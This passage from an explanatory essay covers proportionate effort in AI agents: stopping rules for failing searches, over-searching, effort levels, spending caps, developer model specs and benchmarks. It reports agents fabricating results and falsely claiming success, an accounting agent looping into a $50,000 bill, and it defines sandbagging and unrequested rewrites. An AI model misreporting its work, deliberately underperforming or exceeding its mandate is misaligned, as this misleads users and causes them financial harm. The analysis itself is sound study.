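The price worked much better on Claude Haiku 4.5. On 200 questions, the model's success rose from 52% to 66%, above the 61% it reached with the enforced rule, though part of the difference may come from a fix for badly formatted replies that only the later runs had. The model answered almost every question, but it wasn't responding to the evidence, since it was no more likely to answer when the search had been failing for longer. A developer who knows the limit and only wants more correct answers could reasonably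 choose the price. The team didn't test this model with a doubled limit, so we don't know whether it would drift towards a later deadline as the smaller models did.

Qwen3-32B stopped sooner when it reasoned before each action, but again regardless of the evidence. It answered 97% of questions when the source never worked, up from 11% without that reasoning. When the search recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before it received any real results.

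### Letting the harness stop the search

Under the enforced rule, once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, the harness removes every option except answering. This raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. It also made the number of searches almost independent of the action limit. When the limit was 16 actions and the source never worked, the three smaller models made 3 to 6 searches per question under the rule, compared with 12 to 14 when they were only told the limit.

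Asking the model to judge each result takes three to five extra model calls per question, which could cancel the savings. For three of the four open models, the harness could instead search the agent's reasoning for phrases that dismissed the result, and success stayed within one point. A cruder method, which needs no model, counts a result as useless if fewer than a quarter of the question's main words appear near the start of the result. This method did about as well when the failed results were entirely off topic. When they were on topic but unhelpful, it raised the smaller models' success by only 1 to 3 points, compared with 7 to 9 for the models' own judgements.

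Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without the enforced rule, it answered 69 of 100 questions when the search never worked, and it was somewhat more likely to answer after a longer failure. But the rule took effect on 65 questions, and on 29 of those the model without the rule had used up all its actions. The rule raised its success on the broken source from 40% to 51%. The average gain over all six patterns was about 2 points, which could be chance with so few questions. Newer, stronger models may have less of this problem.

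The main results held on 300 new questions, where all 19 predictions the team had written down in advance came true. They also held in a fact-checking test. However, the failures were artificial, and real tools often return incomplete or outdated results, which are harder to recognise as failures.

The scoring also favours the rule, because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers were right 114 times and failed 170 times. If a wrong answer did as much harm as a right one did good, giving no answer would have been better. An agent that gives up on its source should therefore tell the user that its answer comes from memory. Agents don't reliably do this. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6–26% of the runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently reporting a result it had never obtained. This was most common when the tool returned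 partial data and least common when it returned a clear refusal.

### What persistence is worth

In this experiment, five useless results in a row are strong evidence that a source won't recover, because any source that recovered did so after at most three failures. When sources were changed to recover after five failures, the enforced rule ended the search just too soon, and success fell from 41% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 43% to 29% for Qwen3-32B.

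The right threshold for stopping depends on how often sources recover and how good the agent's answer would be without them. Suppose that after the first useless result, the agent estimates that the fault is equally likely to be temporary or permanent. If it is temporary, each further search has a 20% chance of working. A working search raises the chance of a correct answer to 65%, and each search carries a penalty equal to one percentage point of that chance.

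| Chance of being right from memory | Useless results before the agent should leave |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 10% | 12 |

If the agent has a 40% chance of answering correctly from memory, a successful search is worth 0.25. After eight useless results, the chance that the fault is temporary has fallen from 50% to about 17%. The next search is worth 0.2 × 0.17 × 0.25, or about 0.009, which is too little to justify running it. As with the search for a proof that may not exist, a developer needs a record of how often the source fails permanently.

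An agent also loses less by leaving a source when it has another one to use. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a slower backup search that always worked. In tests where the main search never worked, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, compared with 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 5% to 22% when the harness disabled the broken search after five useless results.

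The other source can be a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that lacks one piece of information and can either search for it or pay a fee to ask a human. The agent only needs to track how many searches have failed. If the fee is low, it should ask at once and keep searching while it waits for a reply. In the paper's example, it should stop searching after five failures and just wait. If the fee is very high, it should search past five failures before it asks, because a late success would save the fee.

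### Questions that more searching can't answer

A search can be useless even when the search tool works perfectly, because the model already knows the answer or because there isn't one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,188 questions for studying this, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some are ambiguous, such as one that asks for the capital of Georgia without specifying the country or the US state.

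Across nine models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached its highest overall accuracy, about 61%, with a limit of three searches. With a limit of nineteen, its accuracy was 60% and it used roughly twice as many tokens per correct response.

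To measure excess searching, researchers took questions that six models had answered correctly, removed searches from the end, and found the fewest that still led to a correct answer. The models had made 70.5% more searches than this minimum. The absolute difference was small, at 0.62 searches per question instead of 0.36, or about one extra search for every four questions. The measure also relies on hindsight, because it counts every search that only confirmed a correct answer as unnecessary.

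One likely cause is that documents rarely mention what nobody knows. The models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more when everything the search returned suggested that a question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when everything seemed to support an answer. Only 13–22% of the documents they found for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer. An agent can therefore mistake a question without an answer for one that needs more searching.

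Xie and colleagues raised correct refusals by 10 to 13 points by telling models that declining was acceptable, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question was answerable. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points. Tests of such remedies need both answerable and unanswerable questions, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this principle to agents with 263 pairs of tasks, and its main score credits an agent only when it handles both tasks in a pair correctly.

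### Stopping before the work is done

An agent that avoids useless searching may start to give up too soon. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) define two stopping errors in *Diagnosing with Insights*. A termination miss occurs when an agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after producing its final answer. Premature termination occurs when it stops before its output meets the requirements of the task. An agent that keeps querying a dead source commits neither error, because it hasn't produced an answer. Its behavior is closer to what they call a step loop, in which an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress.

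How often agents stop too early depends on the task and the limit set on the run. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents pursue cases on behalf of patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long computing tasks, only 19% of unsuccessful runs ended early and 79% ran out of time. More time could help some of the runs that timed out, but would do little for those the agent ended early. Agents' final summaries can also be wrong about whether the task was completed. Of the 717 summaries in *BABA-Bench* that clearly claimed success, 32% came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

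Some early stops are obvious failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to carry out a research project but stopped after about 65 seconds with only a hypothesis. Whether other early stops are failures depends on what the user wanted. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks. Each time, it chose from the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the stated requirements but wasn't the best one. Simon's satisficer would do the same, which would be right if the user had asked only for an acceptable product.

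A harness can stop an agent that has searched too long, and it can also keep an agent from stopping too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an outside program that sent research agents back to work. In one run, the agent tried to stop when its improvement over the starting point was no larger than random noise, and the program made it continue. In another, the extra search found nothing better, and the agent kept the original method.

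But pushing agents to continue on every task improves results on some and worsens them on others. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained with different horizons. The agent with the longest horizon was best at recovering from errors, but on easier tasks it sometimes had a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while fixing it. On one such task it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8 for an agent with half the horizon, and its runs were almost twice as long.

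### Ending runs that will probably fail

Sometimes the agent should stop because it is unlikely ever to succeed. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, tried to predict this for agents that run on a laptop, where a failed task drains the battery. Their predictor is a small classifier that looks at three things after a given step:

- the probabilities of the ten least likely tokens in each step so far
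- the length of each step
- how much each step repeats the one before

Low token probabilities suggest that the model is unsure, and repetition suggests that it is stuck. The classifier uses almost no energy, but it needs training on past runs of the same agent on similar tasks.

The researchers tested it on recorded runs of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, on 500 software bugs. The model fixed 94 of them, and its failed runs used twice as much energy as its successful ones. Stopping the least promising runs after the fifth step would have cut the wasted energy by 18–19% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. For a related model on two sets of web questions, stopping early would have cut the waste by 20–25%, with a similar loss of successes. The classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one run that would succeed and one that would fail, it ranked them correctly about 60–70% of the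 time. For a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, it did no better than guessing.

A false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, which wastes everything the run has used. Pham and colleagues found that stopping too many runs too early could even increase the total waste.

Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on what the user is short of. The failed runs on the 500 bugs used about 1.2 kilowatt-hours, so a 19% saving is at most 0.23 kilowatt-hours, or about 5 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few people would give up up to four working bug fixes to save that much on electricity. But a failed run also took nine minutes on average and used about 3% of a large laptop battery, so someone working on a train with no charger might well prefer to stop.

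## Who decides how much effort a task deserves

Someone on a train with no charger and someone at a desk could ask an agent to fix the same bug and want different amounts of work from it. Effort is proportionate when it fits how much harm a mistake would do, the tolerance the user has stated, and the chance that more work will help.

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and thinks there is a 4% chance that the fix is wrong. Running every test in the project would cost 50 cents and catch a wrong fix half the time. If the program is a personal script and a mistake would cost $10, the tests are worth 0.04 × 0.5 × $10 = $0.20, so the agent should stop. If the program runs a payroll and a mistake would cost $20,000, they are worth $400, so the agent should run them. But if no test covers the part the agent changed, the tests are worth nothing in either case, and the payroll agent should look for another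 way to check. People can replace most of this calculation by stating how much risk they accept. If the payroll team accepts a 5% risk because a person reviews each run before any money goes out, the agent can stop and report the 4%.

The user usually knows the stakes, and the agent knows what it has tried and how likely another attempt is to work. So it makes sense for the user to decide what is good enough and for the agent to judge whether the work meets that standard. But most users don't say how serious a mistake would be or how much risk they accept, so much of the decision falls to the developer who trained the model and chose its default settings.

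### Laziness, sandbagging, persistence and overreach

A lazy agent does less than the task requires, which can be hard to distinguish from sensibly saving effort. Suppose a nightly job has failed, and the agent reads one log, finds a plausible cause, fixes it and stops. That is enough if the job refreshes a dashboard and tomorrow's run will show whether the fix worked. If the job pays salaries, the agent should have tried the fix on test data first. The agent does the same work in both cases, so counting tool calls isn't enough to identify laziness.

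Sandbagging means deliberately doing poor work and passing it off as one's best. Two agents might hand over the same clumsy translation, one after a quick pass because the user wanted a rough draft, and the other after holding back and claiming to have done its best when it could have done much better. A reader can't tell from the text alone which agent was sandbagging. A harder case is an agent that considers a task pointless, rushes it and hands it over without comment. It hasn't lied, but its silence misleads the user, who will assume it tried. If it had said the work was a quick pass, the user could have asked for a better one.

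An overly persistent agent keeps trying after further attempts have stopped being worthwhile. If a download fails because a server is down, it is sensible to try three times over a few minutes, since many such faults are brief, but not two hundred times. Even an agent that doesn't know how often the server recovers can notice that it keeps getting the same error from the same attempt. At worst, persistence can lead an agent to override a safeguard.

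An agent can also do more than the user asked. Suppose a user wants a failing test fixed. The agent finds the mistake, changes three lines, and the test passes. It then rewrites the whole module because the code was untidy. Even if the new code is better, the user now has to review 400 changed lines instead of three, and any of them could contain a new bug. Running the project's other tests would also have been extra work, but it would have helped confirm the fix the user wanted, whereas the rewrite is a separate task.

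An agent fixing a mistake in one function may notice the same mistake in a neighbouring one. Many users would be glad to have that fixed too, but the code may be like that for a reason the agent can't see. Mentioning it takes one sentence and leaves the choice to the user. An agent can also do both too much and too little in a single run, as when it rewrites a module nobody asked it to touch and then doesn't test it.

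### Effort levels, budgets and caps

Claude Code lets the user choose an effort level as well as a model. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that this level affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. At a low level, the model tends to ask for missing information rather than use tokens to find it. The harness sends the level with the request, and Anthropic has trained the model to respond to it.

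The level also determines how thorough and certain the model should be before it treats a task as done, so it is a kind of tolerance without a number. The company with the database can't translate "within 2 points at 95% confidence" into "medium" or "high", so it still has to put the tolerance in its request. The setting also combines things that a user may want separately. A lawyer might want an agent to check every citation but ask before each change. Raising the effort level brings more checking and fewer questions, so the lawyer has to tell the agent in the prompt to ask first.

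Hallie recommends the default effort level for most tasks. Anthropic sets it to match what most people would want to spend, and the model still adjusts its work to the task. For example, if it plans to test three explanations for a bug and the first test finds the cause, it will typically skip the other two. It is more inclined to double-check at a high effort level.

In a guide for users, Anthropic lists signs that the effort level is wrong. With too little effort, the model misses instructions or ends long work before it is finished. With too much, its replies get longer but no better, or it does more than was asked. It may also reach a correct answer, keep checking it and then abandon it. Anthropic suggests running a familiar task at the default level and then one level lower, and comparing how long each run took, how complete the answer was and how much revision it needed.

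This comparison works for faults the user can see, such as a missing section, but a missing check is harder to notice. If the agent at the lower level skips a test that would have passed, its result looks just as good and costs less, and the user may discover the added risk only when a later fix is wrong. Comparing the levels on tasks with planted errors would reveal more.

More effort is also the wrong remedy for some failures. Hallie advises raising the effort level if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests. If it had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, she advises choosing a more capable model. OpenAI's and Google's models have effort settings too, but the CAPTCHA tests showed that raising them helps some models far more than others.

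An effort level doesn't limit what a run can cost. For that, people need a budget or a cap:

| Control | How it works | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort level | The model does more or less work | There is no limit |
| Task budget | The model aims to stay within it | The model tries to finish up |
| Cap on tokens | Software cuts off the reply | The reply may end in mid-sentence |
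| Cap on steps, time or spending | The harness ends the run | The work stays as it is, finished or not |

A task budget gives the agent a chance to hand over something usable, but it works only if the agent complies. The agent may also treat the budget as a target, as the smaller search agents did when they worked right up to their action limit. A cap works whether or not the agent complies, but it can end the work at a bad moment. A developer can use both, for example by telling the agent that it has $150 and having the harness end the run at $200.

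### An accounting agent that spent $50,000

A case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security business Mandiant, shows what can happen without a cap (recounted in Churchill, 2026, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*). An agent at a global financial-services company resolved anomalies in the accounting ledger and could read and change the company's billing databases. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it used on the record failed. Instead of stopping or asking for help, the agent repeatedly tried to correct the record. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

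That comes to about $3.30 a call and at least 250 calls a minute. A $200 cap would have ended the run after about 60 calls, or roughly 15 seconds.

The cap would have limited the bill, but the corrupted record would have remained. If the agent ran again the next night, it would probably hit the same value and spend another $200. Calls made before the cap is reached can also do harm, because an agent that can change a billing database may need only one bad change to disrupt a transaction. And a cap stops large, legitimate jobs as well as loops. If a month-end reconciliation needed $300 of calls, the same cap would cut it off two thirds of the way through.

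A limit on attempts per record would suit this task better. After five failures, which would have cost about $17, the harness could set the record aside, tell a person and let the agent continue with the rest of the ledger. The agent would also need permission to leave a record unresolved, because it has no acceptable way to stop if, under its instructions, every unresolved anomaly counts as a failure.

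A spending cap can't stop an agent until the software behind it registers the spending. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service logs an action within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. At the accounting agent's rate, a day's delay would have cost about $1.2 million. Smaller losses have already happened. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that an agent set up $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who used a forgotten access key to run up more than $18,000 in charges overnight, despite a $1,400 spending cap on the account. A harness can avoid the billing delay by counting the agent's calls and multiplying by their price.

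### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, treats needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. It also tells Claude to say so when it gives less help than the user asked for, rather than quietly handing over weaker work (sandbagging). It says Claude should preferably raise any concerns before starting a task, because leaving a task half-finished can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

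The constitution also allows Claude to bring long autonomous work to an orderly close, or seek a person's attention, if activity keeps growing around a settled question or no person knows that the work is still going on. This guidance applies directly to over-verification, but Claude still has to judge what counts as settled, which is much easier with a stated tolerance.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) was more specific about limits. Before an agent acted on its own, it and the user had to agree on what it could do, how much time and money it could spend, and when it had to pause. OpenAI suggested recording a deadline and a maximum cost. Every agreement had to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent would do nothing more until someone confirmed a new agreement. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before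 it books anything. Any agents it delegated to had to keep to the same terms, because otherwise an agent with $200 to spend could start ten helpers that spent $200 each.

OpenAI's 2025 rules also listed generating tokens as a possible side effect, since it can use up the user's time and money. They required models to keep their actions proportionate to the objective. If a wider task would substantially improve the result, the agent had to ask first, even when the extra work seemed to be in the user's interest. Under that rule, the agent that fixed the test should have proposed the rewrite and waited for an answer. But OpenAI also warned against asking constantly, because people who have to confirm trivial actions get into the habit of approving everything.

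OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values that now organise the document. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes as grasping what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. This should discourage an agent from "fixing" a failing test by deleting it, but it could also encourage the agent to decide that the user would like the module rewritten. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) addresses that risk: the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

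The update expanded the guidance on side effects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also let users override this guidance, which previously nobody outside the company could do. The change seems reasonable for effort alone, because a paying user may want the agent to spare no expense. It is less reassuring when extra work affects other people, such as the recipients of unnecessary emails. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the document, so the document is better evidence of what the company wants than of what its agents do.

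Under both documents, the developer still has its own interest in how much work a model does. A company that charges by the token earns more when its models work longer, which gives it a reason to set a high default effort level. That incentive is weakened because customers may leave if they think they are paying for waste, and because extra work for subscribers, who pay a fixed fee, adds to the company's computing costs. The 2025 Model Spec forbade models to pursue revenue for OpenAI, but such a rule does not apply to the people who choose a model's default settings. Customers can protect themselves by comparing the cost of each completed task at different effort levels.

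### What an agent should report when it stops

When an agent stops, the user has to decide whether to rely on the result. For that, the user needs to know what the agent checked, what it left unchecked, whether it met the tolerance and why it stopped. Suppose the database agent had only $25, enough for 500 checks, and found 52 faulty records. A good report would be:

"I checked 500 records chosen at random and found 52 faulty, so I estimate that 10.4% are faulty, give or take 2.7 points at 95% confidence. You asked for a margin of 2 points, but the money ran out first. About 400 more checks, costing $20, should be enough to reach it. I haven't measured how often I misjudge a record."

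The company can now pay the $20, accept the wider margin or have someone test the agent's judgement. If the agent had reported only that about 10% of the records were faulty, the company would have had no reason to consider these options.

An agent's report should also be proportionate to the task. For a three-line fix, the agent need only say that the test now passes and that it didn't run the others. Skipping those tests may be sensible at a low effort level, but it is always dishonest to imply that they passed. When a claim matters, the agent should attach evidence that someone can check, such as the test output, because *BABA-Bench* showed that agents' own summaries can be wrong about whether they succeeded.

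If an agent stops partway through a change, it should also describe the state it left things in. An agent that has renamed a function in 12 of 40 files should list the 12 and report whether the program still runs. A hard cap can end the run before the agent writes this report. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told agents to prepare for a sudden shutdown before taking irreversible steps, for example by making backups and keeping a clear record of their actions. The harness can help by reserving part of the budget. With a cap of 20 steps, it could tell the agent to stop working after step 18 and use the last two to undo anything half-finished and write the report.

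## Measuring whether effort is proportionate

A good final report lets a user judge a single run, but a developer has to measure many runs to find out whether an agent usually does the right amount of work. Accuracy and token count can each be misleading on their own, because an agent can be accurate even if it works ten times longer than necessary, and it can keep its token count low by giving up.

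Looking at both numbers isn't always enough either. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right once it has written 1,000 tokens, gets another 40 right once it has written 6,000, and never gets the other 20 right. Two imaginary agents, Clock and Evidence, use this model. Clock has a deadline of 6,000 tokens and stops there on every question. Evidence stops when it has confirmed an answer, which takes 2,000 tokens on the 40 easier questions and 7,000 on the 40 harder ones, and it gives up on the remaining 20 after 12,000. Both agents answer 80% of the questions correctly and use 6,000 tokens on average.

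For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent's success does not show that it stops based on the evidence. Their contrast Δ, which compares histories of the same length, can detect whether it does. Moving the deadline would also help distinguish the two cases, because Clock's stopping point would move with it.

### Measures that disagree

The table adds two imaginary agents that use other models. Quick answers almost at once, and Thorough keeps rechecking its work.

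| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Net score | Tokens per correct answer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 50% | 1,000 | 0.48 | 2,000 | 0.19 |
| Clock | 80% | 6,000 | 0.68 | 7,500 | 0.06 |
| Evidence | 80% | 6,000 | 0.68 | 7,500 | 0.06 |
| Thorough | 86% | 16,000 | 0.54 | 18,600 | 0.24 |

The net score is accuracy less a price for the tokens:

net score = accuracy − λ × average tokens

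where λ is the price of a token as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. Here 1,000 tokens cost 0.02, so Thorough scores 0.86 − 0.32 = 0.54. Zhou and colleagues use the same formula but count tokens as a share of the 16,000 they allowed. By their accuracy figures for DeepSeek-R1-32B on AIME problems, the best of the token limits they list is 12,000 when λ is 0, 4,000 when it is 0.5 and 2,000 when it is 1. (They suggest about 6,000 for λ = 0.5, but their own formula gives 4,000 tokens a higher score, 0.34 against 0.31.)

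If nobody knows the right price, a developer can plot accuracy against cost and discard any agent that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining agents form the frontier. All four agents here are on it, so the frontier doesn't rank them, but it shows which prices favour which agent. Quick is best if 1,000 tokens cost more than 0.06, Thorough if they cost less than 0.006, and Clock and Evidence are best in between. The ranking can also depend on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose. When Dong and colleagues varied the share of correct answers that early stopping could lose, which of their two types of stopping rule was cheaper changed in 8 of 15 settings.

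Tokens per correct answer is the total number of tokens divided by the number of correct answers. It doesn't require a price, but it favours agents that give up on hard questions. Quick ranks first on this measure but last on net score.

Real models show the same disagreement. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on logic puzzles and found that the ranking by accuracy only partly matched the ranking by correct answers per 1,000 tokens (a correlation of 0.63). GPT-5 was right 92% of the time and o3 89%, but GPT-5 used about 7,500 tokens per correct answer and o3 about 6,600. Compared with o3, GPT-5 used roughly 34,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Whether that is too many depends on how much a correct answer is worth.

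Kaiser and colleagues also split the measure into parts that point to different remedies:

correct answers per token = share of runs that finish × share of those that are correct ÷ average tokens

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as o4-mini but used 2.3 times as many tokens. Gemini was usually right when it finished, but it often ran out of tokens first. Many weaker models finished without running too long but got the answer wrong, so shortening their reasoning wouldn't help much.

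For search agents, Xie and colleagues add a quarter of a token to the token count for each token the model reads and 500 tokens for each search. By this count, o4-mini used 517 tokens per correct answer at low effort and 1,492 at high effort, while its overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%.

### Regret in hindsight

Regret is the net score an agent would have had by stopping at the best point on every question, minus its actual net score. The best point for Clock's model is 1,000 tokens on the easier questions, 6,000 on the harder ones and 0 on the questions it never gets right. That averages 2,800 tokens and gives a net score of 0.744, so Clock's regret is 0.064. Suppose that stopping at the best points would give Thorough a net score of 0.78 and Quick 0.67, because Quick's model could solve many more questions with a little more time. Quick would then have less regret than Thorough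 despite its lower net score.

Regret is useful mainly for comparing agents with different models, because it separates how well an agent stops from how capable it is. When agents share a model and its reasoning traces, they have the same best stopping points, so regret ranks them in the same order as the net score. Regret can also show where an agent went wrong. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves that a run's regret is the sum of the losses from each wrong decision to stop or continue.

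Published figures for regret are hard to compare because researchers define the best stopping point differently. *TERMINATOR* (2026) uses the point where the reasoning first reaches the model's final answer, even if that answer is wrong. *JET* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions about code, uses the earliest step at which a forced answer gets its highest score. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) uses two reference points, one to measure the largest number of questions the agent could have answered correctly and one to measure how many searches it could have skipped on the questions it did answer correctly.

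Even an agent that always decides correctly can have regret when its decisions are compared with the best ones in hindsight. Suppose a result has a 4% chance of containing an error that would cost $100, and a $1 check would catch it. The agent should make the check because it prevents an average loss of $4. But in 96 of 100 cases the check finds nothing and the dollar was wasted in hindsight, so the agent's average regret is 96 cents. *Late but Valuable* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each decision with the best one given the information available at the time. This method requires tasks whose probabilities the researchers know.

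### Scoring overthinking and underthinking together

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines two sets of questions. The easy set has 1,327 general questions from 72 fields, such as how many centimetres there are in one metre of steel rod, and 133 simple mathematics problems. The hard set has 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 competition problems. It includes only puzzle types on which a small model that reasons before answering scored more than 10 percentage points higher than a much larger model that doesn't.

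On the easy set, a correct answer earns 1 point minus 0.001 for each thinking token, and 0 if it uses 1,000 tokens or more. On the hard set, only accuracy counts. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower one, so a model can't make up for overthinking by being good at hard problems.

| Model | Easy set | Hard set | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
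| o3 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |

Among the 33 models, o3 had the highest score. Qwen3-235B answered 98% of the easy questions correctly when it reasoned first, but it used 1,632 thinking tokens on average, so most of its correct answers earned little or no credit. These scores date from October 2025, and newer models may do much better.

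The scoring has some weaknesses. The limit of 1,000 tokens is arbitrary, and a model can use any number of tokens on the hard set without losing points. The benchmark also counts only the tokens that a model marks as thinking, so a model loses no points for working out the solution in its visible answer.

### What benchmarks show about agents' effort

A user who pays for high effort and gets a correct result can't tell whether low effort would have been enough. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* by running eight models on the same tasks at every effort level. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software problems, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the number of calls to the model nearly doubled.

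When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort was raised from "high" to "extra high" on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per level, and a smaller test with repeated runs suggested that chance could explain such reversals. The extra cost on tasks the model had already solved is much stronger evidence of disproportionate effort.

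Tasks that are too easy can show wasted effort but not the benefit of more effort. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two programming tasks at all five effort levels. On one of them, the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest, but it could not have scored any higher.

Some benchmarks count unnecessary tool calls. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests agents on finding what someone in a conversation is referring to. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate but made 6.27 excess calls per solved task, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 made 0.25 and was slightly less accurate. In *Sophrosyne* (2026), agents inspected up to 65% more database tables than the correct query needed, and raising the effort setting made almost no difference.

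*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) proposes a measure of effort calibration for agents that answer questions from 800 PDF documents. The measure sorts the questions from least to most effort, then keeps a running total of how far accuracy is above or below the agent's average. The score, called the Kuiper statistic, is the difference between the total's highest and lowest values. A high score typically means the agent spends the most effort on questions it gets wrong. People scored 14.6 and the agents between 22.9 and 73.2. The best agent, using Gemini 3 Pro, matched people's accuracy of 82.2% but scored 25.8.

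This measure can reward the wrong agent. Evidence gets its first 80 questions right and its last 20 wrong, so its score is 80 × 0.2 = 16. Clock spends the same effort on every question, so the order is arbitrary and its score is typically about 5. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* acknowledges that a low score can mean either good stopping or effort that never varies. To tell these apart, a tester has to change something about the task and see whether the agent's effort changes with it.

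### A proposed test of response to a tolerance

SimulCost, the physics simulation benchmark, comes close to such a test because it sets looser and stricter accuracy requirements. The following proposed test is more direct. The tester gives an agent the database task with margins of 4, 2 and 1 percentage points, always at 95% confidence, and counts how many records it checks. In the worst case the agent needs about 600, 2,400 and 9,600 records, so the number it checks should quadruple each time the margin halves.

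| Imaginary agent, with a cap of 20,000 checks | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the tolerance | 601 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| Follows it but always doubles the work | 1,202 | 4,802 | 19,208 |
| Ignores the tolerance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uses up the budget | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Two numbers summarise the result. The response is the factor by which effort grows when the margin halves, and it should be 4. The level is the number of records checked divided by the number needed, and it should be 1. The agent that doubles the work has a response of 4 and a level of 2, so it adjusts correctly to the margin but is too cautious. The response should still be 4 if the agent uses a better formula. For example, if 10% of the records are faulty and the agent takes that into account, it needs to check about 217, 865 and 3,458 records as the margin halves each time.

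The tester should count the records an agent checks rather than its tool calls, since an agent can write one short program that checks thousands of records. *E-Bench* (2026) shows that fewer tool calls no longer meant less work when models could put many operations into one block of code. Each record also needs a price, such as the five cents in the original example, so that extra checks aren't free.

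The accuracy of the estimate matters as well as the number of records checked. An agent that checks the first 2,401 records instead of a random 2,401 has put in the right amount of effort but may get the wrong answer. The tester built the database and knows the true share, so they can measure how often the estimate falls within the margin. If an agent's long-run rate of landing within the margin is 95%, then in a test of 200 runs at each margin, the observed rate will usually be 92–98%.

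Ignoring the tolerance and using up the budget both give a response of 1. To separate them, and to find out what else affects the agent, the tester can add controls:

| Change to the task | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Double a budget that was already large enough | Check the same number of records |
| Cut the budget below what the margin requires | Spend it, then report the wider margin |
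| Raise the stakes but keep the stated tolerance | Check the same number, and raise any concern |
| Raise the stakes with no stated tolerance | Check more records |
| Add irrelevant wording | Check the same number of records |

There are reasons to expect agents to fail at matching their effort to the task. Zhang and colleagues' smaller search agents worked longer when their deadline doubled, and *DoGBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stopped after a certain number of turns instead of looking for the decisive fact. Aggarwal and colleagues found that each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question made models write about 42 more thinking tokens.

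The budget control should use an explicit cap instead of the effort setting. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing the setting barely altered the length of two models' reasoning on arithmetic, so an unchanged result might only mean that the setting had not changed how much the model reasoned.

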